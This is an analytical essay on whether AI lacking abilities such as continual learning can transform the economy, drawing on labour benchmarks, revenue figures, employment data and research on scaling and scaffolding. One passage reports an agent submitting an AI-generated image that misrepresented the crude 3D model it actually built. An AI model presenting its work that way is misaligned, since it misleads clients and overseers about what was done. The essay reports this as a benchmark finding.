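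The formula also assumes that people want the extra output. If they prefer to work fewer hours as they become richer, output rises less, although they may be just as well off. Demand could also fall if displaced workers lose their incomes and spend less, which would lead firms to lay off others. Korinek and colleagues leave this effect out of their model.

### New tasks and automated research

Technology has often given people new work to do. According to research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, cited by Korinek and colleagues, the creation of new human tasks roughly kept pace with automation in America from 1947 to 1987, but ran at about half the pace of automation from 1987 to 2017. New tasks help displaced workers find jobs, but if the new work is essential, it adds weak links. Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem by treating inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, so a tractor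 is another way to till the soil. This leaves out entirely new products that people value, so it may understate growth.

Automated research could raise the ceiling on growth by increasing the share of tasks AI can do. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks. They say this estimate is probably too low, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other.

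Coey proposes several ways to update Jones and Tonetti's model for recent progress in AI. In their model a new idea improves machines at every task, but companies would have strong reasons to aim research at whichever task is holding everything back. They also treat all ideas alike, so the model can't represent AI speeding up AI research in particular. Coey also suggests that AI could be more like a growing population of digital workers than like better machinery, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour.

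The formula supports Coey's point about incentives. At s = 0.5, making a tenth of all tasks free raises output by 23% if people currently do everything. If AI already does half the tasks, making another tenth free raises output by 56%, from 4 times the original level to 6.25 times. If AI does 90%, automating half of the remaining tasks quadruples output. The more AI can do without X, the more a company could earn by supplying X, so researchers have the strongest reason to look for a missing ability when it limits growth most severely. That doesn't make the ability easy to build, but a critic can't assume that companies will keep making the same effort to find it.

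## What systems that lack the abilities do in paid work

If AI needed some ability X to have any large effect, systems without X should do little paid work. Firms already use systems that critics say lack such abilities, so the paid work these systems do is evidence about the necessity premise. Continual learning is the easiest of the four abilities to test this way, because the weights of nearly all commercial language models still don't change in response to a customer's work.

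Earnings can mislead as a test of whether a missing ability matters. A system may earn money because a person supplies the ability it lacks. If it earns little, the missing ability is only one possible reason. Firms may be slow to adopt the system, staff may spend too long checking its work, the law may require a person to do the job, or the system may have every ability to some degree but make too many mistakes.

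### Finished projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents mostly on jobs that clients had already paid for. The team, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single jobs. They include 3D product models, floor plans, animated adverts and web games. Each comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. Three people compare an agent's version with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

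In October 2025, the best of six agents had a pass rate of 2.5% on the projects and would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Less than a year later, the pass rates were 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. These scores predate the autumn's models.

Some of the rise came from giving the agents more resources. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first agents had one hour per project and computers that lacked much of the relevant software. Later agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the budget limit per project was $30 in the original tests and $150 for Fable 5.

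At $150 an attempt and a 15.8% success rate, each acceptable project would cost about $950, more than professionals charged on average. Fable 5 probably spent less than $150 on average, since the testers set that limit so that most projects would not reach it. But if the projects it got right were of average value, it would have to spend less than about $100 per attempt to save a client money, and less still if the client paid someone to check the results. A client who knew which projects suited the model could pay much less for each acceptable project.

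The 84% failure rate is poor evidence about continual learning, although it appears to support critics who say that AI lacks something essential. The brief and files contain everything the agent needs, and Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve dealing with clients or working in a team. The agents therefore failed at work that required learning very little about a particular employer.

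The Center for AI Safety also found that the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed for the project. If the inability to learn during a job were the main obstacle, long projects should have gone worse than short ones. But this is weak evidence about jobs that last months, because professionals often spent the hours in these projects on fiddly details. Brand and Burnham give the example of a 3D model and five animations for a set of earbuds, which took a person 60 hours.

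Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations to find out why people had rejected the agents' work. They found that 45.6% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted files and 14.8% were inconsistent, with some counted in more than one category. In one deliverable, a house changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next, which is the kind of mistake that someone who blames a missing world model would predict. Another was an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, a failure that can be explained without a missing world model.

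Many of the failures had a more ordinary cause, because agents could not check and fix their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game. The Center for AI Safety says agents are too optimistic about their work. GPT-5.5, for example, submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom that did not show the crude 3D model it had built. The Center also says that adding the critic improved results, but an automated judge modelled on a demanding client passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. AI checkers can therefore help AI workers, but they share some of the workers' weaknesses.

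### Office tasks, with and without the context

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test that covers more ordinary office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks for 44 mostly digital occupations, whose members together earn $3 trillion a year in the United States. Other experts from the same occupation then compared a model's work with a person's on 220 of the tasks, without being told which was which. They rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the person's in 47.6% of cases. Brand and Burnham report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026.

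These scores are much higher than those on the Remote Labor Index, partly because the tasks are shorter and mostly call for documents and spreadsheets. The prompts also include everything the model needs to know. To find out how much that helped, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

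This experiment is the best support for Patel among the tests of paid work, because only the context changed, not the model or the jobs. An employee learns in the first few months where the figures are and how the manager likes them presented. But the experiment does not show that only continual learning could close the gap. GPT-5 had no colleague to ask and no record of earlier jobs to read, and Amodei thinks those would often be enough.

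*APEX-Agents* (2026) tests part of this by making agents find what they need among irrelevant files in tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The best agent scored 24.0% in January 2026. By late September, *APEX Benchmarks*, the leaderboard run by the test's developer, Mercor, listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%. Mercor had since revised the test, so the two scores may not be comparable. Still, irrelevant files seem to be much less of an obstacle than they were at the start of the year.

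Two other tests show how much scores depend on the choice of tasks. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 professional workflows, the best model passed 45.9%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a best score of 12% in fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. (Patel is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis.) The test deliberately uses hard problems to measure the frontier of AI ability, so a 12% score does not mean that AI can do only 12% of the work in those fields.

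| Test | Work | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (mid-2026) |
| GDPval | Office tasks with full instructions | 47.6% (October 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 24.0% (January 2026) | 75.5% (September 2026, revised test) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Professional workflows | – | 45.9% (late 2026) |
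| GDPx | Hard problems in high-value fields | – | 12% (November 2026) |

None of these tests puts a model in an actual job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, came closer by giving six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two that ranked highest on its general index of AI capabilities. One research organisation is a small sample, but this is the sort of gap between ability and usefulness that Patel has in mind.

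### What checking costs

Part of that gap comes from the time people spend checking a model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that an expert takes 404 minutes to do an average GDPval task, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, at a cost of $86. GPT-5 itself cost under a dollar per task, or about 1/474 of what the expert cost. If the expert reviews each attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt isn't good enough, the expected cost is:

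cost = model + review + (1 − share of attempts that are good enough) × expert

The table applies this formula to GPT-5 and to two better models, assuming that reviews take just as long for all of them.

| Who does the task | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| Expert alone | $361 |
| GPT-5, with 39% of attempts good enough | $307 |
| A model with 74% good enough | $181 |
| A model that is always good enough | $87 |

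GPT-5's cost saving shrinks from 474-fold to 1.18-fold when the estimate includes people checking its work. Even a model that always matched the expert would cut the cost only about fourfold, unless people checked it less. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their estimate leaves out the cost of disastrous mistakes. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost to the human expert, they judged about 3% of its attempts catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis. An employer who fears such mistakes has to keep checking the work, however good the average attempt is.

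Whether this counts as a missing ability depends partly on the definition. A system with the ability to know when its own work is wrong could tell people which parts to check. Models have this ability to some extent, and instructions alone can bring out more of it. When prompted to inspect its own files, GPT-5 looked at images of its finished documents 97% of the time, up from 15%, and its win rate in comparisons rose by five percentage points.

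### Programmers, firms and revenue

Programming shows most clearly what happens when AI speeds up one step of a larger process. He and colleagues (July 2026) report that 802 developers reached 2.09 times their baseline number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's account of their study (September 2026), downloads did not rise to match.

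The two figures are consistent if writing code was about 36% of the work behind a release and nothing else got faster. A 180% increase makes coding activity 2.8 times as high, so the overall speedup would be 1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8), or about 1.3. This calculation is an illustration, because 180% is the top of the range and some of the extra activity may have produced little of value. It also doesn't explain why AI did not speed up the other 64%. Some of that work may need an ability that AI lacks, and some may consist of waiting for a colleague's approval.

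Adoption has been slower across the economy. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on an unchanged Census Bureau survey question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (August 2026). At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years. Firms that don't use AI can't gain from it directly, so slow adoption must explain part of the shortfall, though some firms may have tried AI and found it unhelpful.

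McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, suggests that adoption is an incomplete explanation. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The profit figure measures how many firms reported an effect, not its size, so it would stay flat even if the same 37% were gaining far more than before. Competition may also have led firms to pass some of the savings to customers.

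AI companies' own sales have grown much faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer. A report in mid-August 2026 put it above $40 billion, and in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Reuters reported, from one source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Nobody has published audited figures for either company, and the jump in OpenAI's reported revenue in about six weeks is a reason for caution.

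If both reports are right, the two companies were selling about $135 billion of AI a year. That is strong evidence against the claim that AI cannot have a large effect without continual learning. Patel had linked revenue in the hundreds of billions to progress on continual learning, but the two companies were approaching that level less than a year after his forecast, mostly with models whose weights stay fixed.

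But $135 billion is under 0.3% of Patel's estimate of the world's wages. That is far from transformative, and it is little evidence for or against the claim that AI can't take over whole jobs. Some customers may also be paying for experiments they will later abandon.

Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can use advanced AI profitably. That would explain how AI sales can rise sharply while the typical firm notices little change. A moderate critic could also accept this forecast, arguing that those sectors need the missing ability least.

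### Beginners and small jobs

AI seems to be affecting short jobs and new workers first. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Upwork's managers told investors early in 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. It also cites figures from the data firm Vollna showing that postings fell 32% for writing, 27% for IT and networking and 20% for translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

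Those falls include the effects of anything else that went wrong for the platform. A working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, found a smaller fall. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), the paper tracked 49,610 freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026, and found that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, work history and client ratings also became 7.8% worse at predicting who got hired, while their posted hourly rate became a better predictor.

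Demand for human workers can fall even though AI agents fail most projects on the Remote Labor Index, because the index requires work at least as good as a professional's. Someone who needs three product descriptions may be happy with adequate ones that cost nothing. The index therefore understates how much work AI can displace when customers accept lower quality.

The projects that remain may be getting larger. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have bigger budgets and take more hours. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, but it is consistent with small jobs disappearing from Upwork because clients now do them with a chatbot.

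Young employees show a similar pattern. In an August 2026 update to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they do not see the gap as part of a general loss of jobs.

A lack of continual learning would predict that AI replaces beginners more readily than experienced workers. An AI that doesn't learn on the job competes mainly with people who are also new, and is a much weaker substitute for someone who has spent ten years learning how a firm works. On this reading, AI needs continual learning to replace experienced workers but not to replace beginners.

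Firms may have cut junior hiring because of remote work rather than AI. People can do many of the exposed jobs from home, and managers find it harder to train beginners they rarely see. If remote work is the main cause, young workers should also be losing ground in jobs that people do from home but that AI barely affects. The gap should have started to open in 2020, when offices closed, rather than after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

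### Impressive and useful

Patel argued in December 2025 that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours quotes him in a podcast episode to explain why many forecasters pushed back their dates for human-level AI during 2025. It suggests that one reason for the gap is that models don't improve on the job. It also says that training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, had not made models good at messier tasks like booking a flight.

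The evidence from 2026 supports Patel only in part. Hong's results and McKinsey's flat 37% fit his description, but AI companies' revenue grew much faster than he expected. In the same essay, he wrote that this revenue was four orders of magnitude below office workers' wages, which he put at tens of trillions of dollars a year. The gap was smaller than that even then, because OpenAI's revenue alone had passed $20 billion, about three orders of magnitude below those wages. Based on reported figures for 2026, the gap is between two and three orders of magnitude.

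Patel calls the appeal to slow adoption a "cope" and borrows Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants join the economy immediately, so an AI with human abilities could too. This is a good reason to think that current models lack something. But an immigrant arrives with every human ability, including knowing when to ask for help and taking legal responsibility for mistakes, so we can't tell from the comparison which ability is missing, or whether the obstacle is an ability at all.

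Patel's argument from revenue has the same weakness. He argues that if AI companies aren't earning trillions, there must be more to intelligence and work than he had thought. But revenue could be low because models lack continual learning, make too many mistakes or cost too much to check, and the revenue figures don't show which. Tests that change one thing at a time are more informative, and they point to different causes in different kinds of work. Cutting the context from GDPval's prompts made GPT-5 worse, which supports Patel for office tasks. But the agents on the Remote Labor Index had all the context and mostly failed because their work was poor or unfinished.

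## Scaling, scaffolding and research as ways to supply an ability

The agents that submitted unfinished freelance projects may only need a better way to check their work, while a model that never learns a manager's preferences may need a new kind of training. The persistence premise, that X will still be missing at date T, covers both cases. It holds only if developers do not supply X by then through scaling up existing methods, building better scaffolding, or finding new methods.

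| Route | What developers change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | The amount of computing power and data | The training method, and so what training rewards |
| Scaffolding | Tools, memory files, checkers and the number of copies | The model's weights |
| Research | The training method or the network's design | In modest research, most of the existing model and equipment |

### Scaling and what training rewards

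The best-known argument for scaling is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Chess researchers spent years trying to program what good players understand, but the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that researchers should build in only general methods of search and learning, not their own ideas about space or objects.

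On Sutton's view, a critic who wants developers to install a causal reasoner by hand is repeating an old mistake. But his essay is about the long run. He accepts that building in human knowledge always helps at first, and he gives no dates, so his argument can't show that a particular ability will arrive by 2032.

Sutton himself now doubts that language models follow the lesson. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he said they use massive computation but also huge amounts of human knowledge, and may run out of text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add experience. Sutton replied that nothing rules this out in principle, but in practice it has always turned out badly because researchers get locked into the approach based on human knowledge.

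The history of Go programs supports Sutton's argument only in part. AlphaGo, which began by learning from records of human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later, a version that learned only by playing itself beat that program 100 games to nil. Just as AlphaGo beat a champion before it was surpassed, language models could transform the economy before something better replaces them.

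Whether scaling supplies an ability depends on what training rewards. Pretraining rewards anything that helps a model predict text, including arithmetic and knowledge of how glass breaks. If a model has a weak ability of this kind, a larger model will usually be better at it, because the improvement reduces prediction errors. But pretraining doesn't directly reward remembering a client a month later. The network that predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly didn't need to work out the forces on them, and training it on more orbits might only have improved its predictions of position.

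Reinforcement learning lets training reward more abilities, but mostly ones that a program can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reasoning models jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, was built from WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change would have been hard to detect.

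An early sign that scaling will supply a missing ability is that larger models trained the same way do steadily better on new problems that require it. The problems must be new because a larger model may only have memorised more. Early gains can also be a misleading guide to how fast later gains will come. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* pointed out that the computing power used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every few months because it had started from a small base. Once reasoning training used most of the available computing power, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year.

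### Scaffolding: a language model with a proof checker

Scaffolding works best where a program can recognise success, as it can with mathematical proofs. Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs as code. Its core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. A language model can use it as follows:

1. A person or a model translates the problem into a Lean statement.
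2. The model breaks the proof into smaller claims, called lemmas, and leaves their proofs blank. Lean confirms that the lemmas, if true, would prove the theorem.
3. The model writes a proof of one lemma. Lean accepts it or returns an error message that identifies the problem.
4. The scaffolding puts the error message into the model's context window, and the model tries again. Other copies can work on other lemmas at the same time.
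5. When Lean has accepted a proof of every lemma, the whole proof is complete.

Suppose a proof has 20 lemmas and the model has a 50% chance of proving each one in a single attempt. It would prove all 20 on the first try about one time in a million. If Lean checks each lemma separately and the model retries the ones that fail, it needs about two attempts per lemma, or 40 in all. The model's weights and its error rate per attempt are unchanged, but its errors no longer compound as they do in LeCun's formula.

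Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and it can't suggest lemmas. The model or a person has to supply those abilities.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189*, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in October 2026, along with many other results. Its system used the equivalent of about three hours of heavy reasoning per question on average. The Next Web reported that many of the 722 manuscripts included Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned that results without them might contain errors. Because the model was also new, the release does not show how much of the success came from checking.

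*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more reliable at things it can already do from training that extends what it can do. The same distinction applies to scaffolding. If a model has a 2% chance of writing a valid proof, 200 independent attempts with a reliable checker will produce at least one about 98% of the time. If its chance is one in a million, 200 attempts will produce one about 0.02% of the time. This kind of scaffolding can therefore make a weak ability dependable, but it can do little for an ability that is almost absent.

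Scaffolding can do more when it brings in knowledge from outside the model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) compared scaffolding that GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, built for itself with scaffolding that stronger models built for it. On the coding platform with the largest difference, GPT-5.4 mini's own scaffolding raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points, while the stronger models' scaffolding raised it by 31. Scaffolding from different builders also fixed partly different errors.

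*NeuReasoner* (2026) used structured prompts to draw reasoning out of models without changing their weights. In several areas, the results matched or beat those of models trained to reason, but risk-taking and control under uncertainty were harder to improve. Many models showed a similar weakness in the causal reasoning tests, where they answered questions that the data couldn't settle.

### When better scaffolding doesn't help

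*Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study that tested one language model with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code CLI, a coding agent. Each release attempted 50 bug-fixing tasks. Success rates ranged from 23% to 39%, with no statistically significant upward trend. With so few tasks, the study could have missed a small improvement, but it shows that continued work on scaffolding doesn't guarantee progress.

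Scaffolding can also cause failures. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models on 642 programming tasks with three kinds of scaffolding. Two of the scaffolds used a different version of a standard programming tool than the grading system did. In 13 attempts, an agent rebuilt a component with that version, and the grader then crashed.

Researchers disagree about how much scaffolding matters. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the choice of scaffolding explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task itself. Scaffolding mainly affected token use. The model Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task with one kind of scaffolding as with another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that token use differed by up to 40 times, but success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points. METR, a non-profit that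 tests AI systems, compared two commercial products with its own simpler scaffolding in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It found that the products made no huge difference to the length of task that agents can complete.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with scaffolding designed for programming and 34% with general-purpose scaffolding. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% respectively. These gaps show that poorly suited scaffolding can hide an ability, so critics who test a model only once may wrongly conclude that it lacks that ability. They don't show that developers could double a model's success by improving scaffolding that already suits the task.

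The choice of scaffolding may also matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on a standard programming test, depending on the scaffolding. The later Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, and a scaffold of about 100 lines of code came within a point of the best. The gap may have narrowed partly because higher scores leave less room to improve.

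Training often takes over work that scaffolding used to do. In an August 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI predicted that developers would train agents to work together instead of coordinating them with elaborate prompts. If training does this, a scaffold that supplies a missing ability today is a sign that a later model will have that ability without it. The best early test of a scaffold is to use it with new tasks and a new model. If it helps only on the tasks its designers had in mind, it probably contains their solutions rather than a general remedy.

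### Measuring the gains in computing power

Benchmarks use different scales, so a ten-point gain in mathematics and a ten-point gain in answering questions are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert gains into a common unit. Suppose a developer trains a model with computing power C and then improves it, for example by teaching it to use a calculator. If an unimproved model would have needed computing power C′ to score as well, then:

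compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Davidson and colleagues calculated the gain for Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computing power, so the gain was more than 20-fold. Most of their figures are lower bounds like this one, because they relied on published results and ran no experiments.

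| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts and mathematics | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times as high |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times as high |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times as high |
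| Training on human ratings (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | Unchanged |

If computing power grows fourfold per year, a gain of 5 equals about 14 months of scaling and a gain of 20 about 26 months. A critic who expects X to arrive only with much larger models should therefore allow for it arriving a year or two sooner. But Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make a model as useful overall as five times the training would, because extra training helps with almost everything.

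The InstructGPT figure also shows that an ability can be hard to supply by scaling but easy to supply by other means. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing text, not for doing what a user asks, so GPT-3's ability to follow instructions improved very slowly as the model got larger. The further training that did improve it used about 0.3% as much computing power as pretraining.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applied the measure to o1 and similar models and estimated a gain of about 10, plausibly between 1 and 100. For Anthropic's models, roughly half of the gain came from training and half from letting the model think for longer. About 10% of the tests showed essentially no gain, and gains were smallest in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI cautions that most benchmarks have clear answers, so they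 probably exaggerate how much reasoning training helps with ordinary work.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to reach an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier study had estimated a threefold fall each year from better pretraining, while the MIRI post also counts later improvements. These estimates measure how fast developers catch up with an ability that somebody already has, so they are little help in predicting when X will first appear. They do suggest that X would need much less computing power soon afterwards.

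### Reasoning models as modest research

OpenAI's o1 is the best recent example of a new method that supplied much of a missing ability. Critics had complained that language models could not reason through problems with many steps. Users already knew that prompting a model to think step by step helped. OpenAI trained o1 to do this by having it write out its reasoning on problems with checkable answers and rewarding the reasoning that led to correct answers.

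The research behind reasoning models was modest because it started from an existing language model, kept the same kind of network, and needed no new equipment for the extra training. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning models it studied probably took less than 20% more computing power to train than the models they started from. New research is modest if it meets these conditions and takes a few years at most. Sutton's plan for a system that learns everything from experience is not modest, because he doesn't want to start from a language model. LeCun's JEPA is a borderline case, since researchers have already connected one to a language model.

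Mowshowitz thinks the two years that Patel counted between GPT-4 and o1 include the time needed to have the idea and commit to it. By his estimate, OpenAI had a full version only about four months after it knew the method worked. Patel's count is the better guide to how long supplying X will take if nobody has shown that a method works. Mowshowitz's is more relevant once a small prototype works, though the prototype can still fail when developers scale it up.

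The early sign that research can supply a missing ability is a prototype that keeps its advantage when other researchers repeat the work with larger models. Continual learning has several small prototypes, but none has clearly done this yet.

### Would a new paradigm take decades?

Some critics say modest methods won't be enough and AI needs a new paradigm. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander argues that even needing one would not push human-level AI into the distant future. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that if something has lasted T years, it will probably last about T more. Transformers, the network design behind language models, were nine years old, so he expects an equally important invention in about nine years. He expects one as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, in 16 years.

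Under the usual version of the rule, the chance that the next invention arrives within t years is t / (T + t). This gives a 25% chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years and of a deep-learning-sized one within about five, as Alexander says. The table extends his calculation to other landmarks in his essay.

| Size of advance needed | Age in 2026 | Median wait | Chance by 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
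| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 2 years | 75% |
| Chatbot training (2022) | 4 years | 4 years | 60% |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 years | 9 years | 40% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 16 years | 27% |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 years | 59 years | 9% |

The answer depends heavily on how big the missing idea is, so a critic who says only that AI needs "a new paradigm" has not given a forecast. The rule is also weak evidence, because it uses one past interval to predict the next. An invention as important as the transformer might supply something other than X, so the chance of getting X is lower than the table suggests.

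Alexander expects progress to be faster than the rule implies because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up and now have the computing power to test a new idea at full size. He also argues that AI companies are ignoring alternatives only because scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he argues, they would spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and progress would resume.

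A few months may be too optimistic. LeCun published his proposal in 2022, and four years later work on it had produced useful laboratory results but no general planner. Even a well-funded proposal can go years before anyone makes it work.

The strongest opposition comes from researchers who accept that scaling has worked so far. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* repeats LeCun's objection and quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Now, he said, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers." If the new age of research lasted as long as the first, it would end in about 2033. The Transformer article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

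Byrnes goes further. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quotes him as believing that no change to a language model's later training could give it real continual learning. If he is right, all modest research on continual learning will fail, however many prototypes look promising. The reader could think of no reason for this belief, and suspected that companies had held back on continual learning for practical reasons, since they replace their models every few months anyway.

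In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, bet that researchers would find a new architecture that would be as big an improvement as the transformer was. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission that scaling is not enough. Altman's prediction may support the lack premise, but it weakens the persistence premise, because he expects someone to find the architecture and suggested using AI to look for it.

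### Can AI speed up the search?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the *AI 2027* contributor who replied to Patel, based his earlier date for human-like learning on this possibility. He expected AI to surpass the best human programmers by about early 2028. Research would then speed up so much that an advance that seemed likely to take until 2032 would arrive later in 2028.

That requires about four years of progress in less than one, or at least a fourfold speedup. If AI did part of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, AI would have to do at least 75% of the work. Doing 26% would make research only 1.35 times as fast. The calculation leaves out the extra ideas that thousands of AI researchers might try, which could make the speedup larger, and the wait for experiments to run, which could make it smaller.

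Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The figure measures how much of the activity Claude led, not whether progress sped up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claims that the company has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

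Both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, so outside tests are useful. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and both models are older than the best models available in the autumn. Still, the results suggest that engineering is easier to automate than reaching a conclusion an expert would accept.

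OpenAI's solutions to open mathematical problems show that AI can make original discoveries. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a program can check a proof within minutes, whereas testing whether a new training method works on large models may take weeks of expensive experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* investigates whether the most important algorithmic advances show their benefits only with large amounts of computing power. If they do, AI researchers could not find them by running millions of small experiments.

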